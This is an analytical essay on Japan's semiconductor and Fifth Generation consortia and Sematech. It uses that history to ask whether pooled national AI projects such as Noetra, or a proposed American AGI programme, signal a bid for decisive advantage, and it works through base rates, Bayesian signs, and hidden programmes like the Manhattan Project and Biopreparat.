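Japanese firms had the skills to make personal computers and were in a strong position when the market began. But the big electronics companies treated the personal computer much as they treated mainframes, and each sold its own incompatible design. In the United States, many companies made machines that could run the same programs, so a software company could write one program and sell it to millions of people. In Japan, it had to write a version for each maker's machine or accept a much smaller market.

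This made an old weakness worse. Japanese computer makers were used to writing software to order for large customers, and Fujitsu's software factory was a way to do that more efficiently. Packaged software, which a company writes once and sells to everybody, needs a large common market and a good guess about what strangers will want. Japan had few companies that were good at this. With less software to run, people had less reason to buy computers. Between 1989 and 1994, Japan's share of world demand for chips in computers fell from 41% to 20%. (The 1989 figure also includes equipment for sending data, so the real fall was a little smaller.)

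MITI's aim of matching IBM in mainframes had become part of the problem. It had helped Japanese firms pursue that aim for thirty years, and they had largely succeeded. They won business from IBM in the 1980s, mostly by steadily improving their manufacturing. Then customers began moving to networks of small computers built around microprocessors, and by the early 1990s IBM was in serious trouble. The VLSI consortium had been meant to equip Japan to compete with IBM, but that contest now mattered much less. A state that pools research to catch up with a leader has a clear target, but it can also copy the leader's mistakes.

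Meanwhile, Korean firms were doing in DRAM what Japanese firms had done before them. They spent nearly $1.2 billion in 1984 and 1985 to enter the chip market, and arrived during a recession. But they belonged to large groups that could wait out the recession, and they hired many engineers who had trained in the United States. In 1986 they sold $336 million worth of chips, about 1.2% of the world market. In 1993 they sold $4.77 billion worth, or 5.2%, and Samsung had become the world's largest maker of memory.

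The VLSI consortium may have made this easier, because it had left its equipment suppliers free to sell their machines to anyone. Korean firms could therefore buy much of the equipment that the five Japanese firms had helped to develop. Patient finance and careful manufacturing had won Japan the DRAM market, but other countries could supply both.

The effect shows in the sales of the ten largest DRAM makers:

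| Country | Firms | 1995 sales ($ billion) | 1996 sales ($ billion) | Share in 1996 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5 | 17.2 | 11.0 | 49 |
| Korea | 3 | 13.0 | 8.4 | 37 |
| United States | 2 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 14 |

Japanese firms still had about half of these sales, but the market had become much worse for them. The ten firms' combined sales fell by 37% in one year as prices collapsed. The yen had also strengthened, which made goods made in Japan more expensive abroad. A dollar bought 240 yen in 1985 but only 106 by mid-1993.

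### Did the alarm defeat itself?

If warnings about Japan led the United States to take countermeasures that worked, Japan's failure to dominate computing is no evidence that the danger was small. The two main countermeasures in chips were a trade agreement and a research consortium.

The agreement grew out of a series of legal complaints. In June 1985 the American chipmakers' association complained that Japan was keeping its market closed, and soon afterwards Micron accused Japanese firms of dumping 64K chips. Intel and two other companies then made a similar complaint about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off. In December the Commerce Department opened a case of its own on larger DRAMs. To settle these cases, Japan signed the Semiconductor Trade Agreement in September 1986. It had three main parts:

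- The Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese firm's DRAMs and EPROMs in the United States. A more efficient firm could have a lower minimum.
- MITI monitored the prices and output of these chips and several others.
- Japan agreed to open its market further. A secret side letter gave a target of 20% for foreign firms.

DRAM prices stopped falling and then rose to a peak in 1988 and 1989, partly because demand was strong. Prices were well above the official minimums. But Japanese firms had also cut production, and MITI now had an office that was widely understood to be coordinating them. American critics had long complained that MITI organised Japanese industry like a cartel, and the agreement gave it a formal reason to do so. By one estimate, Japanese firms made an extra $3 billion to $4 billion. American computer makers, who paid the higher prices, successfully pressed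 for weaker price rules when the two governments renewed the agreement in 1991. It lapsed in 1996.

The agreement did little to bring American firms back into DRAM, the product it protected most directly. They recovered mainly in microprocessors, where they had never lost the lead. This is the best reason to doubt that the agreement saved the industry, but it may have helped indirectly. Some industry officials said that higher EPROM prices gave Intel the money to develop its microprocessors. Andrew Grove, who ran Intel, also thought that pressure to buy foreign chips had led Japanese computer makers to use Intel's. Both claims are plausible, but they come from people who had wanted the agreement.

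The agreement may have hurt Japan more by making DRAM so profitable. According to Langlois and Steinmueller, high prices kept Japanese firms investing in a product that was about to become a low-margin commodity, and attracted competitors from Korea and Taiwan. Korean firms had made their first large investments before the agreement, so it didn't cause their entry, but it must have helped them survive and grow. If alarm about Japan's lead in memory chips helped end that lead, it did so largely by accident.

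### What Sematech did

The second countermeasure more closely imitated the VLSI consortium. In 1987, after the Defense Science Board's warning, fourteen American companies formed Sematech to develop better ways of making chips. The Pentagon paid $100 million a year, and the members together paid the same amount. Like the Japanese consortium, Sematech relied heavily on staff lent by its members.

Sematech soon ran into the same difficulty. By 1989 it had a large modern factory in Texas, but its members could not agree on a research programme, mainly because they did not want to share their know-how. So it turned to helping American makers of chipmaking equipment. Its spending on projects with them rose from $30 million in 1989 to $130 million in 1991. Three members left, apparently because they disagreed with the change. Tarui had restricted his laboratory to similar subjects from the start,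 so rival chipmakers in two very different countries ended up cooperating on roughly the same thing, which was help for their common suppliers.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, found that Sematech reduced its members' own research spending by a total of about $300 million a year. They compared members with non-members using data on American chipmakers from 1971 to 1993, allowing for differences between firms, between years and in firms' ages. They reasoned that spending would fall if Sematech mainly let members share work that each would otherwise have done alone, and rise if it committed them to research that would benefit the whole industry.

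This fall in spending is some of the most direct evidence that pooling can save firms from paying for the same research several times. It also weakens the case for the subsidy, since firms that save money by sharing have a reason to do it without state help. But *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later assessment, describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. The fall could also mean that members simply did less research. The results for profits, investment and productivity might have shown which explanation was right, but Irwin and Klenow found them much less informative.

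Sematech was probably useful to its members, and most of those who stayed said they were pleased with it. It probably did not cause the American recovery, which had begun before Sematech had many results to show. According to *No Thanks For Sharing*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Irwin and Klenow gave more credit to the falling dollar, the trade agreements and the declining importance of memory chips. Memory's share of the market was actually rising, but memory mattered less to American firms once they had other products to sell.

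So the countermeasures explain only part of what happened. Without them, American firms would probably have had a harder time in the late 1980s, and Korean firms might have grown more slowly. But the countermeasures didn't create the personal computer or Intel's position in that market, or make Japanese computer makers choose incompatible designs. Japan's lead would probably have stayed confined to memory even without them.

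### Japan tries again

In the 1980s MITI moved its chip research towards longer-term goals. One programme studied three-dimensional circuits, chips for extreme conditions, and electronic devices built from proteins. None of this work had a significant commercial effect.

When Japan's share of the chip market fell in the 1990s, the firms and the ministry went back to something more like the VLSI consortium. In 1996 ten Japanese chipmakers set up a joint company called Selete to test equipment for a new, larger wafer. MITI supported ASET, a research association whose work included lithography. The firms had also started STARC, a centre that paid for university research on chip design. By then the Japanese were partly copying Sematech, which had been a copy of the VLSI consortium.

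These bodies did not stop the decline. Selete and ASET were well suited to improving manufacturing, but Japanese firms were already good at that. The firms had too few microprocessors and other profitable designs that customers abroad wanted, and too little money to keep up with Samsung's investment in memory. STARC did work on design, but research on design methods could not give Japan a popular computer standard or a large software industry.

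The firms eventually pooled their businesses as well as their research. In 1999 NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM operations in a company that became Elpida, and Mitsubishi Electric later added its own. Elpida went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron, one of the two American firms that had stayed in DRAM in 1986, bought it.

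## What the Japanese case implies for judging pooled AI efforts

In July 2026 Japanese companies started another joint project, this time in AI. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, a new company that plans to build large AI models for robots and factories. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) names Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda as the core members. All five firms from the VLSI consortium are taking part. Noetra's engineers are on loan from its members and from AIST, the state research institute that absorbed the Electrotechnical Laboratory in 2001.

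### Why governments pool AI work today

Noetra is much bigger than its predecessors. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that the state will provide up to 1 trillion yen over five years, with later payments depending on progress. *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) puts METI's grant for the first year at 387.3 billion yen. That is about seven times the whole budget of the Fifth Generation project.

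Japan's announcements also sound ambitious. A 2025 law committed the country to promoting AI, and CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reports a government plan to have 10 million AI robots at work by 2040. A Taiwanese report, 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) ("44 Japanese Giants Form Noetra"), adds that Japan hopes to win more than 30% of the world robot market. Someone who read the Fifth Generation plans as a bid for dominance could easily read these announcements the same way.

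The details suggest that Japan is mostly trying to catch up. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, wants to bring together Japan's scattered AI researchers and offer the world a "third choice" besides American and Chinese systems. The project will depend on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, in a data centre that should open in June 2028. Noetra also plans to make its models available to outsiders in stages. Its maximum subsidy over five years is about 1% of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, based on figures that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave to a House committee in April 2026.

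The United States is pooling resources too. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which links the supercomputers and scientific data of the national laboratories so that researchers can use AI on them. The order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Li (2025) argues in *America's Genesis Mission* that concentrating resources on a single breakthrough doesn't suit AI. Li works at a state-run institute in Beijing, so the article may not show what Chinese officials privately think. But the programme has an obvious practical purpose, because sharing computers the government already owns is cheaper than buying more.

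China, the country Americans most often suspect of a bid for dominance, seems to pool its AI companies less than Japan does. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power. Kulacki's *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025) reports that a Chinese AI expert at a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025 described hundreds of small and medium-sized companies competing with one another. Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) calls this competition brutal. If these accounts are right, pooling is currently a better sign that a country is behind than that it is about to dominate.

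### The call for an American AGI programme

The best-known proposal for a real bid came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 its twelve members unanimously approved the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose leading recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as AI that at least matches people in every kind of thinking and surpasses the sharpest minds at every task.

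The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. The commission's plan would be a looser form of pooling than a joint laboratory, because the companies would stay separate and the government would direct them mainly through contracts.

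The report describes at length China's large subsidies, which are meant to make the country self-sufficient and dominant in key sectors, including chips, robotics and AI. Americans once made much the same claims about MITI, and China may well have such aims. But a country can want a dominant AI industry without trying to build AGI before anyone else.

The newsletter Obsolete pointed this out on the day the report appeared. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found that the 793-page report mentions AGI only in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. It also called the commission's definition of AGI inconsistent, since a system that is merely as good as people would not surpass the best of them. China's main AI plan, from 2017, set the goal of leading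 the world by 2030, but by Obsolete's estimate, its target for the size of China's AI industry was smaller than the forecast for the American one.

Later Chinese plans look similar. Transformer found no mention of AGI in the AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Several Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

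This evidence can't settle what China intends. A government with a secret AGI programme would leave it out of its published plans, and American export controls limit how much Chinese companies can spend on the best chips, so their spending may not show how much they would like to do. But the critics are right on their main point, that the commission asked for a race without showing that there was one.

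As in the 1980s, the people raising the alarm also stood to gain from it. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. The article discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the research groups that shaped American policy on Chinese chips.

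### Races that turned out to be imaginary

Critics of the idea of an AI race with China often mention Japan. Carnegie Endowment (2019) compared American worries about Chinese AI with fears of Japan's rise in the 1980s, and attributed both more to American insecurity than to the rival. Mercatus Center's *'Japan Inc.' and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse* notes that some recent books on China have nearly the same titles as older ones on Japan. One trade official who warned in 1988 that Japan was overtaking the United States has since written a book about China.

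Nuclear weapons provide more serious examples. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build more. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* quotes a 1961 intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, when the United States had about forty. Army and Navy officials had doubted that the gap existed, but the alarmists sidelined them. The rush to build missiles is part of the reason a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

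The Manhattan Project began partly because scientists feared a German bomb, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme by June 1942. The *Bulletin* article accepts that American scientists were right to go ahead given how little they knew, which makes the example harder to use as an argument for caution. The project produced a real weapon even though the race was imaginary. A country can start a project to protect itself and end up with a decisive advantage, so showing that Japan's motives were defensive in 1976 would not have shown that its project was harmless.

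These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember them as false alarms. Governments have missed real threats too. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, although the CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date. The Mercatus Center essay points out that the writers who warned about Japan hardly considered China. The history is good evidence that experts misjudge their rivals, but not that they always overestimate them.

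### Why China may be different from Japan

The most obvious difference is military. Japan was an ally with American bases on its soil, and neither of its computer projects had a military purpose. China is a rival that could fight the United States over Taiwan. Even the Mercatus Center essay, which mocks the panic about Japan, calls China a far more serious threat than Japan ever was. A November report on Chinese AI by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) includes an annex about the developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

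Some of the new warnings closely resemble the old ones. *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues, 2026) predicts that China will dominate most of the advanced industries that national power depends on unless Western policy changes. Gresser made a similar forecast about Japan in 1980. That forecast was wrong, though the argument about industry could sound convincing. The new forecast may still be right. The rivalry is new, and it makes a bid more likely and a mistake more serious.

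The rivalry also changes how people interpret openness. ICOT's openness was one of the better reasons to think it harmless. Chinese companies now release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The House Homeland Security Committee sees this as a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and compares it with the spread of cheap Huawei network equipment. That is possible, since a company can later charge for services built around a free model. But users who have downloaded a model can keep running it whatever China does, so this dependence is weaker than Cray's dependence on Japanese chips.

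Computing power matters more than it did in 1982. ICOT's programs ran faster when it added processors, but no number of processors could have produced the general intelligence that some people expected. Developers of today's models have found that training with more computing power usually makes the models more capable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites forecasts that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A state that pooled several companies' chips could therefore train a stronger model than any of them could alone. The VLSI consortium could not gain in this way, because combining the output of five firms' factories gives a larger supply of memory chips without improving their quality.

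However, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that even if American controls deny China the best training chips, it can gain an advantage by using open models throughout its factories and collecting data there. This would be the kind of gradual industrial lead that Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected from Japan, and it wouldn't require pooling.

AI may also speed up its own development. Faster computers always helped engineers design the next chips, but people still did most of the research. AI systems can increasingly do research on AI, and some fear that each generation will build a better successor more quickly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats this possibility as central to the American debate over chip controls.

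If AI speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage in capability can grow while its lead in time stays the same. As an invented example, suppose two countries improve their AI at the same rate and one is six months ahead. At a certain level, AI doubles the speed of further research. The leader reaches that level first and, over the next six months, makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. Then the follower reaches the same level and speeds up too. The gap in capability has doubled, but the follower can now cover it in six months, so the leader is still six months ahead.

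So faster progress makes a lead worth more without necessarily making it last longer. Whether the lead was decisive would depend on what the leader could do in those six months, especially whether it could stop the follower. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Obsolete reprinted, asked advocates of a race what they would do with a year of AGI supremacy, and suspected they had no idea. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage among the hard problems an American national project would face. Barnett and Scher want an international halt to dangerous AI development, so they are not neutral about such a project, but its supporters would have to solve the same problem.

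Followers can also narrow the gap by copying. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a country can gradually lose its lead in AI, as Japan lost its lead in memory chips when Korean firms bought the same machines.

### How little two cases can tell

Even if AI were just like memory chips, two projects would be a very small sample. Suppose that pooled projects lead to dominance at some unknown rate, *p*, and that one project's result has no effect on another's. The chance that two projects both fail is (1 − *p*)². By the usual 95% standard, we can rule out a rate only if it would make two failures less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is therefore:

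(1 − *p*)² = 0.05

1 − *p* ≈ 0.22

*p* ≈ 0.78

Even if pooled projects led to dominance 78% of the time, two failures in a row would not be surprising enough to rule out that rate. Bringing the upper limit on the rate below 10% would take 29 failures with no successes.

The result also depends on what counts as success. Japanese firms came to dominate memory chips, and if we credit the VLSI consortium with this, the record becomes one success in two. The usual 95% range for the success rate then runs from about 1% to about 99%, which rules out almost nothing. If success means a decisive advantage over other states, the record is no successes in two. People who disagree about the lesson of the Japanese case may just be defining success differently.

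The two projects were not really independent, since anything peculiar to MITI or Japanese industry could have affected both results. We may therefore learn less from them than from two unrelated cases.

Branstetter and Sakakibara studied a larger sample of about 145 Japanese consortia, none of which gave Japan a decisive advantage over other countries. By the same calculation, the upper limit on the rate at which consortia produce such an advantage is about 2%. But hardly any of those projects can have been aiming for one, so the low rate applies to a new project only if it is ordinary joint research.

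That question also needs a different base rate. The calculations above cover how often pooling leads to dominance, whereas a government watching a rival wants to know how often pooling is part of a bid for dominance. The Japanese record is even less useful for this, because historians still disagree about what Japan intended.

### What pooling adds to an estimate

Even without a reliable base rate, we can ask how much the news that a rival is pooling its AI work should change our estimate of the chance that it is bidding for decisive advantage. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 2,000 situations in which a state could be making such a bid, and it really is in 100 of them, or 5%. Suppose also that states pool their AI work in 90% of bids and in 45% of the other situations.

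| Situations | Bids | Other cases | Share that are bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| With pooling | 90 | 855 | 10% |
| With pooling and a strong sign | 45 | about 43 | 51% |

In this example, states pool in almost every bid, but news of pooling raises the estimated chance of a bid only from 5% to about 10%. This is because pooling is only twice as common in bids as elsewhere, and most situations are not bids. Pooling would be strong evidence of a bid only if states seldom pooled for other reasons, and Noetra and the Genesis Mission suggest that they often do.

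The last row adds a sign such as an army taking over the computers that train a country's best models. This sign appears in half of all bids but in only 5% of other cases, so seeing it raises the estimate from 10% to 51%. An analyst would therefore learn much more by looking for one such sign than by studying the pooling itself.

Much also depends on the starting estimate. If we start at 1%, pooling raises the figure to 2% and the strong sign raises it to 17%. If we start at 20%, they raise it to 33% and 83%. People who say that China is not Japan are in effect arguing for a higher starting estimate, and the military rivalry gives them a good reason. But a higher starting estimate doesn't make pooling better evidence.

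The calculation also assumes that the strong sign is independent of the pooling. If the analyst then counts the project's secrecy as another sign ten times as common in bids, the estimate jumps to 91%. But armies usually keep their projects secret, so if the army has taken over, the secrecy adds little evidence and the estimate should stay close to 51%. Repeated reports can mislead in the same way. Some of the charts that the American intelligence staff circulated in 1983 took their figures from computer magazines, so an official who read both could easily have counted one claim twice.

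Failing to find a sign is weaker evidence than finding it. Half the bids in this example never show the strong sign, so its absence lowers the estimate only from 10% to about 5%. If bidding states also try to hide the sign, its absence is even weaker evidence.

### Signs that would have helped

Five signs might have distinguished the Japanese projects from a bid for decisive advantage. The table compares the projects with two secret programmes, the Manhattan Project and the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme of the 1970s and 1980s. The GDP shares for the Japanese projects are rough estimates.

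| Sign | VLSI consortium | Fifth Generation | Manhattan Project | Soviet biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of national effort | about 0.01% of GDP | about 0.002% of GDP | 0.4% of GDP in 1944 | tens of thousands of staff |
| Secrecy | public project, some results withheld | mostly open | secret | secret |
| Firms' or country's best staff | some | some, mostly young and on loan | many leading physicists | scientists from leading institutes |
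| Military control | none | none | US Army | defence ministry, behind a civilian front |
| Proven method | largely | no | known physics, untested bomb | yes |

**Share of national effort.** This sign clearly separates the Manhattan Project from the two Japanese projects. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, about forty times the VLSI consortium's share of Japanese GDP and some two hundred times the Fifth Generation's. Anyone could have made a similar comparison in 1983, since MITI published its budgets.

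Spending is a much worse guide today because private companies already spend on AI at this scale. Chan put the combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, which is about 2% of American GDP and five times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. These companies are competing for customers, so their spending doesn't show that the American state is trying to gain anything.

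Who controls the computing power may be more informative. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how the US government might centralise AGI development without nationalising any company. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept defence contracts and can control the supply of essential materials and services. The government could take most of the available computing power for its own project, which would in practice stop anyone else from training the most advanced models. Whether the law allows this is disputed. A state that did this would give up a great deal of business, so it would be unlikely to do it just to save money.

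Even this sign has an innocent explanation in some countries, since a government that can't buy enough advanced chips may ration them. American export controls give China a reason to do so. Rationing would be more alarming in the United States, where chips are easier to get.

**Secrecy.** AI companies keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, as the firms in the VLSI consortium did. Governments also have a defensive reason for secrecy. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that companies may be unable to protect their models from hostile states without government help. So secrecy is common even in projects that are not bids.

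A sudden change is more revealing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that well-known American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Leading AI companies already publish less than they once did, so an outsider today would need a more specific sign, such as prominent researchers leaving rival companies at about the same time without saying where they are going.

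Rival firms don't willingly give up their best people, so lending them to a joint project is a sign of commitment. Some firms were reluctant to lend researchers to ICOT, which should have lowered estimates of what the project could do. Their reluctance was weaker evidence of what MITI wanted, because a government can be serious about a project that its companies dislike.

Military control is probably the best sign of intention, and neither Japanese project had it. Control would mean that officers decide what a laboratory works on and who may use the results. A contract alone is not enough, because armed forces now buy AI from many companies. Transformer reports that Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, which shows only that the American military is a large customer.

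An observer can use the presence or absence of a proven method to judge whether a project is likely to work, but not to judge what its sponsors want. A state may commit to a project before it has a proven method. The US Army took over the atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942, and physicists did not achieve the first controlled chain reaction until that December.

The Japanese case is least reassuring about AI on this point. In 1983 a well-informed sceptic could say that nobody knew how to build the intelligent machines MITI had promised. Developers now have a method that has produced more capable models year after year, so the main reason for doubting the Fifth Generation project doesn't apply to a state that pools its AI laboratories today.

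### Programmes that stayed hidden

By these signs, neither Japanese project looked much like a bid for decisive advantage, and an outsider could have learned most of this at the time. The Manhattan Project and the Soviet programme would have been much harder to judge because their governments hid the signs.

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most of them did not know what they were making. Few members of Congress knew what the money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Soviet spies told Moscow a great deal about the project, but Germany and Japan never understood how far it had progressed. The project published no budget or staff figures that a foreign analyst could have used to assess it.

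The Soviet Union went further and hid its weapons work inside a civilian organisation. In 1972 it signed the treaty that bans biological weapons. A year or two later it set up Biopreparat, which officially developed vaccines and other medicines. Biopreparat did some of that work but also developed weapons for the defence ministry. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the plant, but Western governments learned how large the weapons programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

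The Soviet biological weapons programme may not strictly have been a bid for decisive advantage, since some of its leaders believed that the United States had a similar programme. It still shows how a pooled civilian project can be a front. Foreign scientists who visited Biopreparat's institutes could see real medical research there, and an analyst who relied on such visits would have wrongly concluded that the work was civilian.

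TRON, Japan's personal-computer project, is a milder example. According to MIT Technology Review, MITI "made sure to cover its tracks" there. Governments choose which joint projects to announce, and they have good reason to announce the ones that will upset foreigners least. The projects outsiders can study are therefore likely to be less harmful than the ones they can't. This is a reason not to infer too much from ICOT's openness, or from Noetra's.

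A large AI project should be harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, at least for now. Barnett and Scher think rival states can probably see much of each other's AI projects as long as the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, though they warn that this could change. The largest data centres use about as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them during construction.

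But satellites that can spot a data centre can't show how its computers are being used. The same building can be used to answer customers' questions one month and to train a secret military model the next, much as Biopreparat's factories could make either medicines or weapons. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that an American AGI project should include a team working on ways to verify international limits on AI, possibly with controls built into the chips. Such controls might let inspectors check how a country was using its computers, which its government has good reason to conceal.
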